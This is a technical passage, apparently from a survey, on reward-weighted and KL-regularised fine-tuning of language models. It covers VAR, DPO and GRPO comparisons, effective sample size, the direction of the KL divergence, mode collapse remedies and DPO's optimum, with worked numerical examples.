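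Qin and Springenberg tested graded weights on simulated walking robots. They sorted the best 10% of recorded runs into overlapping quality classes, so that better runs appeared more often in the training data. On mixed-quality data for one robot, this raised the score from 58.8 to 66.2, and importance weights raised it to 75.8. On recordings from an expert policy, all three scores were about 109, presumably because the runs hardly differed in quality.

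Some methods take the weights from the model alone. Dynamic fine-tuning, for example, weights each token by the probability that the model gives it. *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Zhu, Su and colleagues, 2026) analyses this method using the framework of reward-weighted regression. Dynamic fine-tuning improved results in some reasoning domains but was unstable on other tasks.

### VAR, a direct attempt at the tilted distribution

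Filtering uses the reward only to choose responses. Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *RLHF in an SFT Way*, instead start from the forward KL derivation above and keep its exponential weights. They call the method variational alignment with re-weighting (VAR). For each response $y_i$ to a prompt $x_i$ in a small batch, the algorithm computes the reward, estimates $Z(x_i)$ from the batch, and takes a gradient step on

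$$\frac{1}{B} \sum_{i=1}^{B} \frac{e^{r(x_i, y_i)/\beta}}{\hat Z(x_i)}\, \log \pi(y_i \mid x_i)$$

where $B$ is the batch size, 8 in the main experiments.

The models came from the Llama and Qwen2.5 families and had 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. The main training set was OffsetBias, 8,500 samples of preference data designed to counter common reward-model biases, such as a preference for long answers. Du and colleagues had first tried the training split of the helpfulness and harmlessness conversations they used for testing. They dropped it because the reward model often scored the rejected answer above the preferred one, and a method that computes its weights from these scores is especially sensitive to such errors.

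When training started from pretrained models, VAR achieved a higher average reward than DPO on all ten models, by 2.6 to 14.7 points. When it started after an initial round of supervised fine-tuning, VAR scored higher on nine of the ten. The comparison with GRPO covers two models.

| Model | Method | Average reward | Time per epoch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | GRPO | 68.23 | 2 h 54 min |
| Qwen2.5-3B | VAR | 67.25 | 42 min |
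| Llama3.2-3B | GRPO, after supervised fine-tuning | 60.34 | 3 h 8 min |
| Llama3.2-3B | VAR | 61.51 | 37 min |

VAR scored within about a point of GRPO, sometimes higher and sometimes lower, and took a quarter to a fifth of the time. In the abstract of the version published in 2026, Du and colleagues say VAR is more than five times faster, which matches the Llama run (5.1 times) but not the Qwen run (4.1 times). VAR scores its training responses and stores the results before training starts, so the time per epoch probably excludes that work.

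The same reward model supplied the training weights and the test scores. This favours VAR over DPO, which trains only on the preference pairs. A higher score may therefore reflect a closer fit to this reward model rather than better answers. Score and quality can differ widely, as in one of the paper's examples, where the prompt asked how to find out how much fuel a car holds. The reward model gave 60.75 to the DPO model's long answer, which included irrelevant details about gas storage limits, and 31.69 to VAR's short, correct answer.

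Du and colleagues therefore also asked GPT-4o to compare the models' answers with the preferred answers in the test set. VAR won more often than DPO in most of these comparisons, but about as often on Llama2-13B and slightly less often on Qwen2.5-14B. This is better evidence that VAR improved on DPO in these experiments, but they report no such comparison for GRPO.

The GRPO result on Llama also looks weak. GRPO started from a fine-tuned model and reached 60.34, while DPO from a fine-tuned version of the same model reached 69.00 elsewhere in the paper. GRPO may have needed more tuning. In the same comparison, the row for the untrained Llama3.2-3B repeats the numbers for the untrained Qwen2.5-0.5B from an earlier table. That table gives the correct Llama average as 30.33, not 29.06. This error doesn't affect the comparison between the trained models.

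A second experiment used 10,000 training prompts from UltraFeedback, a dataset in which several language models answered each prompt and GPT-4 rated the answers. VAR used the answer with the highest average rating. Qwen2.5-7B averaged 68.4 after VAR on four benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics, programming and reasoning, compared with 61.8 before training and 57.4 after DPO. But its accuracy on school mathematics fell from 86% to 74% with both methods.

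### Does the implementation follow the derivation?

The derivation assumes that the training responses come from the reference model. Those in OffsetBias and UltraFeedback come from existing datasets. If $\mu$ is the distribution of responses in the data, the weighted loss has a different optimum:

$$\pi_{\text{fit}}(y) \;\propto\; \mu(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

The method's target is the data distribution reweighted by reward, and the reference model no longer appears in it. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) similarly describes reward-weighted fine-tuning as matching the data distribution multiplied by the reward.

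Suppose the dataset in the four-response example contains A, B, C and D equally often. With $\beta = 1$, the fitted probabilities are 0.03, 0.09, 0.24 and 0.64, while $\pi^*$ gives 0.15, 0.24, 0.32 and 0.29. The fitted model has a higher expected reward than $\pi^*$, 2.49 compared with 1.76, but its $J$ is only 0.93. A developer might prefer this model, especially if good writers supplied the data. But it doesn't solve the KL-regularised problem, and $\beta$ no longer controls the penalty for moving away from the reference model.

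The correct fix would be to multiply each weight by $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)/\mu(y)$, but $\mu$ is unknown for a dataset collected from people or from many models. Qin and Springenberg had this problem with Gemini Flash. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same data first would help, because it brings the reference model closer to $\mu$. VAR's runs from pretrained models skipped this step. With UltraFeedback, choosing the top-rated answer also skews the data toward highly rated answers before the reward weights skew them again.

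The estimate of $Z$ departs from the derivation too. The algorithm uses

$$\hat Z(x_i) = \frac{1}{B} \sum_{j=1}^{B} e^{r(x_i, y_j)/\beta}\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_j \mid x_i)$$

and the paper introduces the $y_j$ as samples from the reference model. For such samples, the plain average of $e^{r/\beta}$ already estimates $Z$, and the extra factor counts the reference probability twice. In the four-response example, the formula would average 0.71 instead of 3.43. It would be correct, up to a constant, for responses spread evenly over everything the model could write. Du and colleagues do assume this for large batches, but a batch of eight relevant, fluent answers is nothing like an even spread over all possible text.

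Seven of the eight answers in a typical batch also belong to other prompts. The reward model has to judge, say, a recipe as an answer to a question about tax, and the reference model gives such a mismatch almost no probability. If each token has probability 0.5 in the right answer and 0.2 in a wrong one, then at 50 tokens the right answer is about $10^{20}$ times as likely. Unless the rewards outweigh this, the sum reduces to the single term $j = i$, and the weight becomes

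$$\frac{e^{r(x_i, y_i)/\beta}}{\hat Z(x_i)} \;\approx\; \frac{B}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i \mid x_i)}$$

The reward cancels, leaving a term that is many orders of magnitude larger for the responses least likely under the reference model. Training was stable in the reported runs, so the code may well scale the probabilities in a way the printed formula doesn't show, such as averaging over tokens.

Du and colleagues tested their estimate by varying the batch size on Qwen2.5-7B. The benchmark average was 67.49 with a batch of 2, 68.28 with 4 and 68.42 with 8. They also estimated $Z$ from eight responses that the reference model wrote for each prompt, which is closer to the derivation but takes much more computation. The average was then 68.32, and they conclude that the batch estimate is just as good. They also report that the batch estimate's variance drops sharply as the batch grows and is lower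 than that of the eight-response estimate for small batches.

The benchmark scores hardly depend on how one estimates $Z$, but this doesn't show that the estimate is accurate, because an estimate with low variance can still be consistently wrong. The scores could be insensitive to the estimate because $Z$ only sets how much each prompt counts. When a prompt has a single response in the data, as in the UltraFeedback runs, a sufficiently flexible network does best by copying that response, whatever its weight. The weights can then affect the result only through how the network generalizes across prompts. Fine-tuning on the same responses with equal weights would show how much the weights contribute, but the paper's tables of scores don't include it.

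### How many responses still count?

Even with responses from the right model and the exact $Z$, uneven weights waste data. The usual measure is the effective sample size, the number of equally weighted responses that would carry as much information:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\big(\sum_i w_i\big)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}, \qquad \frac{n_{\text{eff}}}{n} \;\to\; \frac{\big(\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[e^{r/\beta}]\big)^2}{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[e^{2r/\beta}]}$$

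The expression on the right is the limit as the number of samples $n$ grows. In the four-response example with $\beta = 1$, it is $3.428^2 / 31.08$, or 38%, so 100 weighted responses are equivalent to 38 equally weighted ones. With $\beta = 0.5$, they are equivalent to 11. For filtered fine-tuning, the fraction is the share of responses that pass the filter.

If the rewards of the reference model's responses follow a normal distribution with variance $s^2$, the fraction is

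$$\frac{n_{\text{eff}}}{n} \to e^{-s^2/\beta^2} = e^{-2\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi^* \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})}$$

At a divergence of 5 nats, the effective sample size is about one per 22,000 responses. At 10 nats, the value Ziegler et al. used for one task, it is about one per 490 million. No preference dataset has even a thousandth that many responses to one prompt.

This measure depends on the variance of the weights, which can make the problem look worse than it is. Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, proved that the required number of samples is roughly $e^{\mathrm{KL}}$, where the divergence is from the target to the sampling distribution. For weighted fine-tuning, this is $e^{\mathrm{KL}(\pi^* \| \pi_{\text{ref}})}$, or about 148 samples at 5 nats. Importance sampling is accurate with many more samples than this, but almost certainly fails for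 some averages with many fewer. *Entropy minimizing distributions are worst-case optimal importance proposals* (2022) also treats the KL as the right guide to the logarithm of the sample size, and the variance as a more conservative one.

This threshold is only approximate. As *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling* (2026) stresses, the theorems are more precise, and they also depend on how much the logarithm of the weight varies across responses drawn from the target. With normally distributed rewards and a KL divergence of 5 nats, its standard deviation is 3.2, and adding one standard deviation to the exponent raises the number of samples from 148 to about 3,500. A more concrete check is how often the reference model produces a response at least as good as the average response from $\pi^*$.

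| KL from the reference model to reach (nats) | exp(KL) | Draws per response at least as good as the average of π* | Draws per effective sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7 | 44 | 55 |
| 5 | 148 | 1,300 | 22,000 |
| 10 | 22,000 | 260,000 | 490 million |

All three measures grow exponentially with the divergence. The figures apply to each prompt separately, so they are too high for a network that learns about one prompt from the responses to others. They don't measure how much that sharing helps.

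Too few samples also produce a misleading answer rather than an obviously noisy one. Chatterjee and Diaconis show this for weights normalised to sum to one within the sample. Suppose the rewards are normally distributed, the divergence is 10 nats and we have 148 responses. Their theorem implies that, at least 92% of the time, a group of lower-weight responses that should have 29% of the probability gets all of it, because the sample contains none of the better responses.

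The weights in a sample may not show that an important response is missing. Chatterjee and Diaconis caution against judging convergence by the variance measured in the sample. If a sample in the four-response example happens to miss D, the most important response, the remaining weights are more even, and the measured effective fraction is typically about 57% instead of the true 38%.

### Normalising within a small batch

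If we have several responses to one prompt, we can avoid computing $Z$ by dividing each weight by the sum of the weights in the batch. This is consistent, meaning that the error vanishes as the batch grows. Small batches introduce a bias, because a response with a large weight also enlarges the sum we divide it by, so its final share is too small. With a batch of one, every response has a weight of 1 and the reward has no effect.

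The four-response example shows how slowly the bias disappears. D should have a probability of 0.293.

| Responses per batch | Average share of the weight that goes to D |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.09 |
| 8 | 0.19 |
| Unlimited | 0.293 |

Averaging over more batches doesn't remove this error, because each batch has the same bias. Training on a million batches of two would still give D a probability of 0.09. The bias always pulls the fit back towards the reference model, so it acts like a larger $\beta$. VAR's estimate of $Z$ also includes the response whose weight it normalises, so it has the same kind of feedback. Estimating $Z$ from separate samples removes the feedback, but the reciprocal of a noisy estimate still has its own error.

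### Sampling again from newer policies

The natural way to address uneven weights is to collect new responses once the policy has improved. Dong and colleagues say they made RAFT iterative because the theory of learning from fixed data requires the dataset to cover everything the best policy might do, which is hopeless with so many possible responses. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* similarly argues that, without negative examples, the loss favors policies that stay near the data, which limits progress until new responses are sampled.

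Splitting the tilt into several rounds can greatly reduce the number of responses needed. Suppose the rewards are normal and the optimum is 5 nats from the reference model. If we divide the tilt equally among five rounds and sample from the newest policy each time, every round moves the policy only 0.2 nats. The effective sample size is then 67% of the responses in each round, compared with one in 22,000 for a single step.

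As with any repeated reward-weighted regression, training must then stop at a set point, or the weights must include the correction $\pi_{\text{ref}}/\pi_k$, where $\pi_k$ is the policy that generated the responses. The corrected weights are proportional to $\pi^*/\pi_k$, so they become more even across responses as the policy approaches the optimum.

Like PPO and GRPO, a method with this correction has to sample from its current policy, score the responses and use the reference model's probabilities throughout training. It still avoids negative weights and a value function. But it loses most of VAR's speed advantage over GRPO, which came from not generating text during training.

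## What difference does the direction of the KL divergence make?

Weighted fine-tuning minimises the forward KL, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi^* \,\|\, \pi)$, while maximising $J$ minimises the reverse KL, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$. Both are minimised at the tilted distribution $\pi^*$, so the direction matters only when the model cannot represent $\pi^*$ or when training stops early.

The reverse KL only partly explains why models' answers become less varied after reinforcement learning, although many researchers blame it. The target distribution is often narrow itself, and policy gradients can make a policy narrower than its target even when the model could represent the target exactly.

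### Fitting one normal distribution to two

Suppose the target is an equal mixture of two normal distributions with means −3 and 3, each with variance 1, and the model can only be a single normal distribution. The forward KL is smallest when the model matches the target's overall mean and variance, which are 0 and 1 + 3² = 10. The reverse KL is smallest when the model almost coincides with one of the two components. Which component the model ends up near depends on where training starts.

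| Fitted distribution | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|
| Mean 0, variance 10 | 0.46 | 0.94 |
| Mean 3, variance 1 | 8.31 | 0.69 |

The forward KL averages over samples from the target, so it becomes very large if the model gives almost no probability to some of them. The wide curve avoids this, but it puts 25% of its probability between −1 and 1, where the target has only 2%. The reverse KL averages over the model's own samples. If these all lie near 3, the target's other peak at −3 hardly affects the average. Textbooks therefore call the forward KL mass-covering and the reverse KL mode-seeking, where a mode is a region of high probability.

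The value 0.69 is almost exactly $\log 2$, the reverse KL that results from dropping half the target's probability mass. More generally, if a policy equals $\pi^*$ restricted to a set of responses with total target probability $m$ and renormalized, its reverse KL is $\log(1/m)$. By the objective-gap identity, its $J$ is only $\beta \log(1/m)$ below the maximum. With $\beta = 0.01$, dropping half the target's mass lowers $J$ by only 0.007, even though the forward KL is infinite because the policy gives zero probability to responses that $\pi^*$ can produce.

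*KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) points out that "mode-seeking" and "mass-covering" describe how a restricted model compromises. A model with a separate probability for every outcome can reproduce both peaks under either divergence. Language models are far more flexible than a single bell curve, but they use the same parameters for every prompt, so it is hard to say how much they have to compromise.

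### Distribution matching for language models

Before 2025, most work on the forward KL for language models used distributional policy gradients, which *Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Energy-Based Sequential Models* introduced in 2019. Unlike weighted fine-tuning on fixed data, this algorithm samples from the current policy. Its update and the one for the reverse KL have the same form:

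$$-\nabla\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi^* \,\|\, \pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\!\left[\left(\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi(y)} - 1\right) \nabla \log \pi(y)\right]$$

$$-\nabla\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\!\left[\log\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi(y)}\; \nabla \log \pi(y)\right]$$

Minimizing the KL divergence in either direction raises the probability of responses that the policy produces too rarely. The forward KL weights each sample by the ratio of its target probability to its probability under the policy, and the reverse KL weights it by the logarithm of that ratio.

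Khalifa, Elsahar and Dymetman used the forward KL divergence in 2021 to make a language model satisfy stated constraints while staying as close as possible to the original model. Korbak and colleagues cited this method, called generative distributional control, in their argument against the reinforcement learning view. To keep training stable, Khalifa and colleagues replaced the model that generated the samples only when the estimated divergence from the target had decreased.

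In 2022, Korbak, Elsahar and colleagues showed that policy gradients with a KL penalty are also a form of distribution matching. They borrowed the baseline from reinforcement learning, a quantity subtracted from the weights to make the gradient less noisy. Go and colleagues extended the algorithm in 2023 to all f-divergences, the family

$$D_f(\pi, \pi^*) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi^*}\!\left[f\!\left(\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi^*(y)}\right)\right]$$

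for a convex function $f$ with $f(1) = 0$. Each sample then has the weight $-f'(\pi/\pi^*)$. Both directions of the KL belong to this family.

These methods never became as popular as PPO or DPO. Pandey and colleagues (2024) attributed this mainly to the high variance of the gradient estimates, which their method, BRAIn, reduces with a baseline computed from the same samples. For example, if rewards are normally distributed and the optimum is 5 nats from the reference model, the forward KL weights have a variance of about 22,000 at the start of training, while the reverse KL weights have a variance of 10. Both variances fall to zero as the policy approaches the target, but the forward version must first get through the high-variance early part of training.

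### A narrow target

GX-Chen and colleagues asked whether even a perfect optimiser would produce varied answers. They call a target multimodal if every high-reward response has a high probability, and they show that common settings often prevent this. Their argument uses the odds formula for the tilted distribution, in which a reward gap of $d$ between two responses multiplies their reference odds by $e^{d/\beta}$.

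Correct answers with equal rewards keep their reference odds whatever the value of $\beta$, so 9 to 1 stays 9 to 1. If the rewards differ even slightly, a small $\beta$ changes the odds enormously. With $\beta = 0.001$, reportedly a common value, a reward gap of 0.1 multiplies the odds in favor of the higher-reward answer by about $10^{43}$.

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) concludes from the same formula that KL regularisation prevents mode collapse, because every response keeps a positive probability. The two papers agree on the mathematics but use the word "collapse" differently. A response with a probability of $10^{-43}$ is still in the distribution, but in practice it will never be sampled.

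Between these extremes, $\beta$ determines which answer dominates. In one of GX-Chen and colleagues' small experiments, one region had reward 0.75 and a log-probability of −4.05 under the reference model, and another had reward 1 and a log-probability of −5.95. The formula predicts that the two are equally likely when $\beta = 0.25/1.9 \approx 0.13$. In the trained policy, the more likely region switched between $\beta = 0.15$ and $\beta = 0.10$.

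Their remedy, mode anchored reward augmentation (MARA), changes the reward so that the target gives all good responses the same probability. Among the sampled responses whose reward exceeds a threshold, MARA takes the one most likely under the reference model as an anchor $z$. Every other good response $y$ then gets the reward

$$\bar r(y) = r(z) + \beta \log \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(z)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$$

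If two correct answers have reference odds of 9 to 1 and $\beta = 0.1$, the rarer answer gains 0.22 in reward, just enough to make the odds even.

GX-Chen and colleagues tested this by training Qwen2.5-3B to output either 1 or 2, with a reward of 1 for both. With ordinary KL regularisation at various strengths, all but one run ended up producing a single answer. With MARA, many runs produced both about equally often. Since MARA changes only the reward, this is good evidence that the target distribution matters.

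It does not show that the original target caused the collapse, though. Equal rewards only preserve the starting model's imbalance. Most of the collapsed runs settled on 1, which the starting model preferred, but some settled on the less likely answer and so moved away from their target. The model could easily represent any split between two digits, so a lack of flexibility cannot explain the collapse either.

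MARA's gains were smaller on more realistic tasks. On creative questions, Qwen3-1.7B averaged 4.14 functionally distinct answers after MARA with the usual penalty, compared with 3.96 after GRPO and 4.01 before training. The standard errors were about 0.24, so these differences could be noise. MARA scored slightly lower than GRPO on a measure of variety in meaning. In a drug-discovery task, MARA found more unique high-scoring molecules (6,834 compared with 6,569), but they fell into fewer structurally different groups (59 compared with 67).

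MARA also has a drawback for open-ended text. Among responses above the threshold, the reference model no longer gives more weight to fluent ones, so the reward model alone has to detect strange text.

### Changing the divergence

In *Whatever Remains Must Be True*, Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2026) argue the opposite. Their target is the reference distribution restricted to correct answers, which is the limit of $\pi^*$ as $\beta$ approaches 0 when rewards are 0 or 1. This target includes every correct answer the reference model can produce, so they conclude that the target is sound and that the reverse KL causes the loss of variety.

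To test this, they kept the target fixed and varied the divergence. Their method, α-DPG, gives each sample the weight

$$\frac{1}{1-\alpha}\left[\left(\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi(y)}\right)^{1-\alpha} - 1\right]$$

This weight equals the forward KL weight at $\alpha = 0$ and approaches the reverse KL weight as $\alpha$ approaches 1. The two KL weights differ most for responses that the policy almost never produces, such as a response with a probability of 0.3 under the target but one in a million under the policy.

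| Divergence | Weight when sampled | Weight × policy probability |
|---|---|---|
| Forward KL (α = 0) | 300,000 | 0.3 |
| Halfway (α = 0.5) | 1,093 | 0.001 |
| Reverse KL (α → 1) | 12.6 | 0.00001 |

On average, the forward KL strongly raises the response's probability, while the reverse KL barely does. But a batch of 512 samples has a 99.9% chance of not containing the response, so in practice the forward KL is much better at keeping responses from becoming rare than at recovering lost ones. Kruszewski and colleagues found training unstable for $\alpha$ of about 0.5 or less unless they capped the weights, and capping also weakens the forward KL's effect on lost responses.

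They trained a 7-billion-parameter model to write mathematical proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check them. They sampled 256 attempts at each of 200 held-out problems and called a problem easy if at least 80% of its attempts succeeded.

| Training | Problems that became easy | Solvable problems that became unsolved |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO without a KL penalty | 81 | 24 |
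| α-DPG, α = 0.999 | 68 | 16 |
| α-DPG, α = 0.25 | 26 | 3 |
| GRPO with β = 0.1 | 34 | 3 |

The two α-DPG runs have the same target but different results, so the divergence affects the outcome. However, GRPO with a KL penalty also lost only three problems, and it made more problems easy than α-DPG did with $\alpha = 0.25$. It still minimises a reverse KL, but toward a broader target, so changing the target kept problems solvable about as well as changing the divergence did. α-DPG with $\alpha = 0.25$ had the highest chance of any method of succeeding at least once in 256 attempts.

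Kruszewski and colleagues acknowledge they can't tell whether the divergence matters because the network cannot represent the target or because training takes a different path. Training lasted only 200 steps, so the runs may have been far from any optimum. They suggest testing this by raising $\alpha$ gradually during training. If the outputs stayed varied, the path would matter more than the final divergence. The evidence so far comes from one model and one kind of task.

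Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Mode Collapse*, also blame the reverse KL. Their method, DMPO, adds a term to GRPO that compares two distributions over each group of sampled answers, one based on the exponentiated rewards and the other on the policy's probabilities. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on difficult optimisation puzzles such as finding short routes. DMPO scored 43.1% and GRPO 38.4% on solution quality relative to a conventional solver, with invalid solutions scored as zero.

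This gain is weak evidence about the effect of the KL's direction. The added term is a squared error, which Li and colleagues chose over the forward KL for stability. A policy trained only on this term, without the GRPO loss, scored 38.5%, almost the same as GRPO. The term also uses the average log-probability per token instead of the probability of the whole response, so the target distribution is very narrow. For two 400-token answers whose rewards differ by 0.1, an exact match at temperature 1 would make the better answer $e^{40}$ times as likely. Li and colleagues report lower entropy with DMPO than with GRPO, so the better scores are not evidence of more varied answers.

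Other papers change the penalty against the reference model. *The Choice of Divergence* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), for example, recommends other f-divergences. A different penalty also changes the optimal distribution, so such experiments cannot separate the effect of the KL direction from the effect of changing that distribution. *SAGE* (2026) reviews several ways of loosening the penalty and finds that they can raise the chance of at least one success in many attempts, but often make training unstable or lower the success rate of a single attempt.

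### When probability multiplies its own update

A third explanation concerns the path of training. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, studied exact gradient ascent on expected reward, with a separate adjustable score (a logit) for each outcome. The logit of outcome $i$ changes at the rate $\pi_i a_i$, where the advantage $a_i$ is its reward minus the current average. The log-odds of two outcomes therefore change at the rate

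$$\frac{d}{dt} \log\frac{\pi_i}{\pi_j} = \pi_i a_i - \pi_j a_j$$

If two correct answers have the same advantage, the more common one grows faster simply because it is more common.

Suppose a policy gives one correct answer with probability 9%, another with 1%, and a wrong answer with 90%. By the time 90% of its answers are correct, the first correct answer is about 73 times as likely as the second, up from 9 times. When 99% are correct, it is about 240 times as likely. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026) proves for a similar model that the correct answer with the highest initial probability eventually ends up with all the probability, although it earns no more reward than the other correct answers.

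A KL penalty changes the objective, so exact gradient ascent settles at $\pi^*$, where the odds are 9 to 1 again. Sinha and colleagues' claim that collapse is inevitable even with the penalty is therefore too strong. But the gradient that restores the rarer answer is proportional to $\beta$ and to that answer's own probability, so a policy can stay much narrower than its target for a long time after a fast rise in reward.

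Without a penalty, the policy gradient multiplies each outcome's signal by the policy's own probability. The reverse KL gradient does the same because it averages over the policy's samples. In the same model, minimizing the forward KL changes each logit at the rate $\pi^*_i - \pi_i$, without that multiplication, so the logit of a rare response rises in proportion to how far its probability is below the target.

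Sinha and colleagues' remedy divides each outcome's reward by its current probability. The logits then change at the rate

$$r_i - \pi_i \sum_k r_k = \Big(\sum_k r_k\Big)\left(\frac{r_i}{\sum_k r_k} - \pi_i\right)$$

The remedy follows the forward KL gradient toward a distribution proportional to reward, so it changes both the direction of the KL divergence and the target distribution. It also drops the reference model unless one adds a separate penalty. The practical version estimates each outcome's probability from its frequency in the sampled group. Full responses almost never repeat exactly, so the method needs a rule for when two responses count as the same outcome.

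The test used a grid with several equally good destinations and a known desired distribution. In two dimensions, GRPO concentrated on one destination, while the modified version covered all of them and reduced the distance from the desired distribution from 0.028 to 0.003. In four dimensions, the distance fell only from 0.00052 to 0.00037. All methods had an entropy bonus. If such a bonus applies to each move, it favours destinations that many routes reach, so GRPO's collapse onto one destination may not come from expected reward alone.

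### Forgetting old behaviour

In a model with two components, one for old behaviour and one for new, Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan find that the reverse KL protects old skills and the forward KL discards them, the opposite of what the usual labels would suggest. The ideal result gives the old behaviour a fixed share, say 30%. Suppose the components don't overlap and the model already represents both correctly, so training only has to set the old component's weight $w$.

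Supervised fine-tuning on new examples minimises a forward KL, which here equals $\log\frac{1}{1-w}$. This is smallest at $w = 0$, so the model forgets the old behaviour completely. Reinforcement learning toward the ideal mixture minimises the reverse KL

$$w \log\frac{w}{0.3} + (1-w)\log\frac{1-w}{0.7}$$

which is smallest at $w = 0.3$. Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan prove similar results for overlapping normal distributions. They also show that learning the new component disturbs an already correct old one very little under the reverse KL, by an amount that shrinks exponentially with the square of the distance between them.

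The two objectives differ in target as well as direction. Minimising the forward KL causes forgetting here because the training data contain no old behaviour. If 30% of the examples showed the old behaviour, the forward KL's optimum would also be $w = 0.3$. The comparison reflects common practice, in which fine-tuning data cover only the new task while RLHF's target includes the reference model, but it does not show that the reverse direction itself prevents forgetting.

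The reverse KL can also fail in practice when old behaviour becomes rare. If the behaviour appears in 1% of the policy's samples, a batch of 64 has a 53% chance of containing no examples of it, and the update then has no information about it. Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan recommend adding old samples to each batch, with weights that correct for the addition. With the reverse KL, this makes the gradient more reliable without changing the optimum, whereas adding old samples to the training data for the forward KL does change the optimum.

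## Do methods that fit the closed-form solution, such as DPO, reach it?

DPO reaches the tilted distribution if people choose as the Bradley-Terry model predicts, the network can represent that distribution, and the comparisons are unlimited and link every relevant response. Real preference data never meet the last condition. Many policies then share the lowest DPO loss, and some of them are worse than the reference model. Related methods fit the same formula by least squares. They constrain the policy more tightly than DPO does, but most of them need a good estimate of the partition function.

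### How the partition function cancels

Taking the logarithm of the formula for $\pi^*$ and solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

Rafailov and colleagues substitute this expression into the Bradley-Terry model. Both responses in a pair answer the same prompt, so $\beta \log Z(x)$ appears in both rewards and drops out of their difference. Replacing $\pi^*$ with the policy in training and maximising the likelihood of the labellers' choices gives the DPO loss:

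$$L_{\text{DPO}}(\pi) = -\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma(\beta h)\big], \qquad h = \log\frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}$$

The quantity $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ acts as an implicit reward. In the four-response example with $\beta = 1$, the implicit rewards of the tilted distribution are −1.23, −0.23, 0.77 and 1.77, which are the true rewards minus $\log Z$. Rafailov and colleagues prove that the substitution loses no generality, because for every reward function there is a policy whose implicit reward matches it up to a shift that depends only on the prompt.

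Each gradient step raises the log-probability of the preferred response and lowers that of the rejected one. The step is proportional to $\sigma(-\beta h)$, the probability that the implicit reward assigns to the wrong choice. This weight is 0.12 for a pair ranked correctly with an implicit reward gap of 2, and 0.88 for a pair ranked incorrectly with the same gap. Rafailov and colleagues found that the model could degenerate without this weighting.

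### When the minimiser is the tilted distribution

For any pair, the expected loss is lowest when $\sigma(\beta h)$ equals the share of people who prefer the first response. If the Bradley-Terry model holds, $\pi^*$ achieves this for all pairs at once. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) confirm in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* that DPO and RLHF then have the same optimum. For $\pi^*$ to be the only minimiser, the comparisons must also link all the responses, directly or indirectly. With four responses, comparing A with B, B with C and C with D would be enough.

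Under these conditions, DPO's solution doesn't depend on which model wrote the responses. DPO fits the ratio of $\pi$ to $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and the distribution $\mu$ that the responses come from affects only how much weight each pair gets in the loss. Weighted fine-tuning on data from $\mu$ instead converges to $\mu\, e^{r/\beta}$.

That advantage disappears if the preference model is wrong. Suppose 60% of people prefer A to B, 60% prefer B to C, and 60% prefer C to A, which can happen when labellers have different tastes. No set of rewards fits these choices. If the three pairs are equally common, the best fit gives all three responses equal rewards, and DPO returns the reference model. If most of the data instead compare A with B, DPO favours A over B.

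Even when the model holds, the optimum may differ from the labellers' ideal distribution. *A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences* (2023) considers labellers who prefer responses in proportion to their probability under an ideal distribution $p$. DPO then converges to a distribution proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}\, p^{1/\beta}$ instead of $p$, and an experiment with a synthetic annotator confirmed this prediction.

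### Where the probability can go

Suppose the data in the four-response example contain unlimited comparisons of C with D and none involving A or B. With $\beta = 1$, the loss determines only the ratio of C's probability to D's.

| Policy | A | B | C | D | DPO loss | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.500 | 0.300 | 0.150 | 0.050 | 0.693 | 0.750 |
| Tilted distribution | 0.146 | 0.238 | 0.323 | 0.293 | 0.582 | 1.232 |
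| DPO with a separate logit for each response | 0.514 | 0.308 | 0.093 | 0.085 | 0.582 | 0.727 |
| Nearly always A | 0.970 | 0.010 | 0.0105 | 0.0095 | 0.582 | −0.506 |

The last three policies all have the lowest possible loss. The fourth almost always gives the worst answer, and under it D has lost probability although labellers prefer D to C. Gradient descent from the reference model ends at the third policy if every response has its own logit. Each step raises D's logit and lowers C's by the same amount. C is also a good response, so the expected reward hardly changes, and $J$ ends slightly below its starting value.

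Responses share parameters in a real network, so ordinary training can lower the probability of the preferred response. Suppose a model gives a short, a medium and a long answer with probabilities of 20%, 20% and 60%, and training can change only how strongly the model favours longer answers in general. Labellers compare the short answer with the medium one, and 73% prefer the medium one. Fitting this preference with $\beta = 1$ changes the probabilities to 4%, 10% and 86%. The medium answer loses about half its probability because the model now favours the long answer more, although labellers never judged it.

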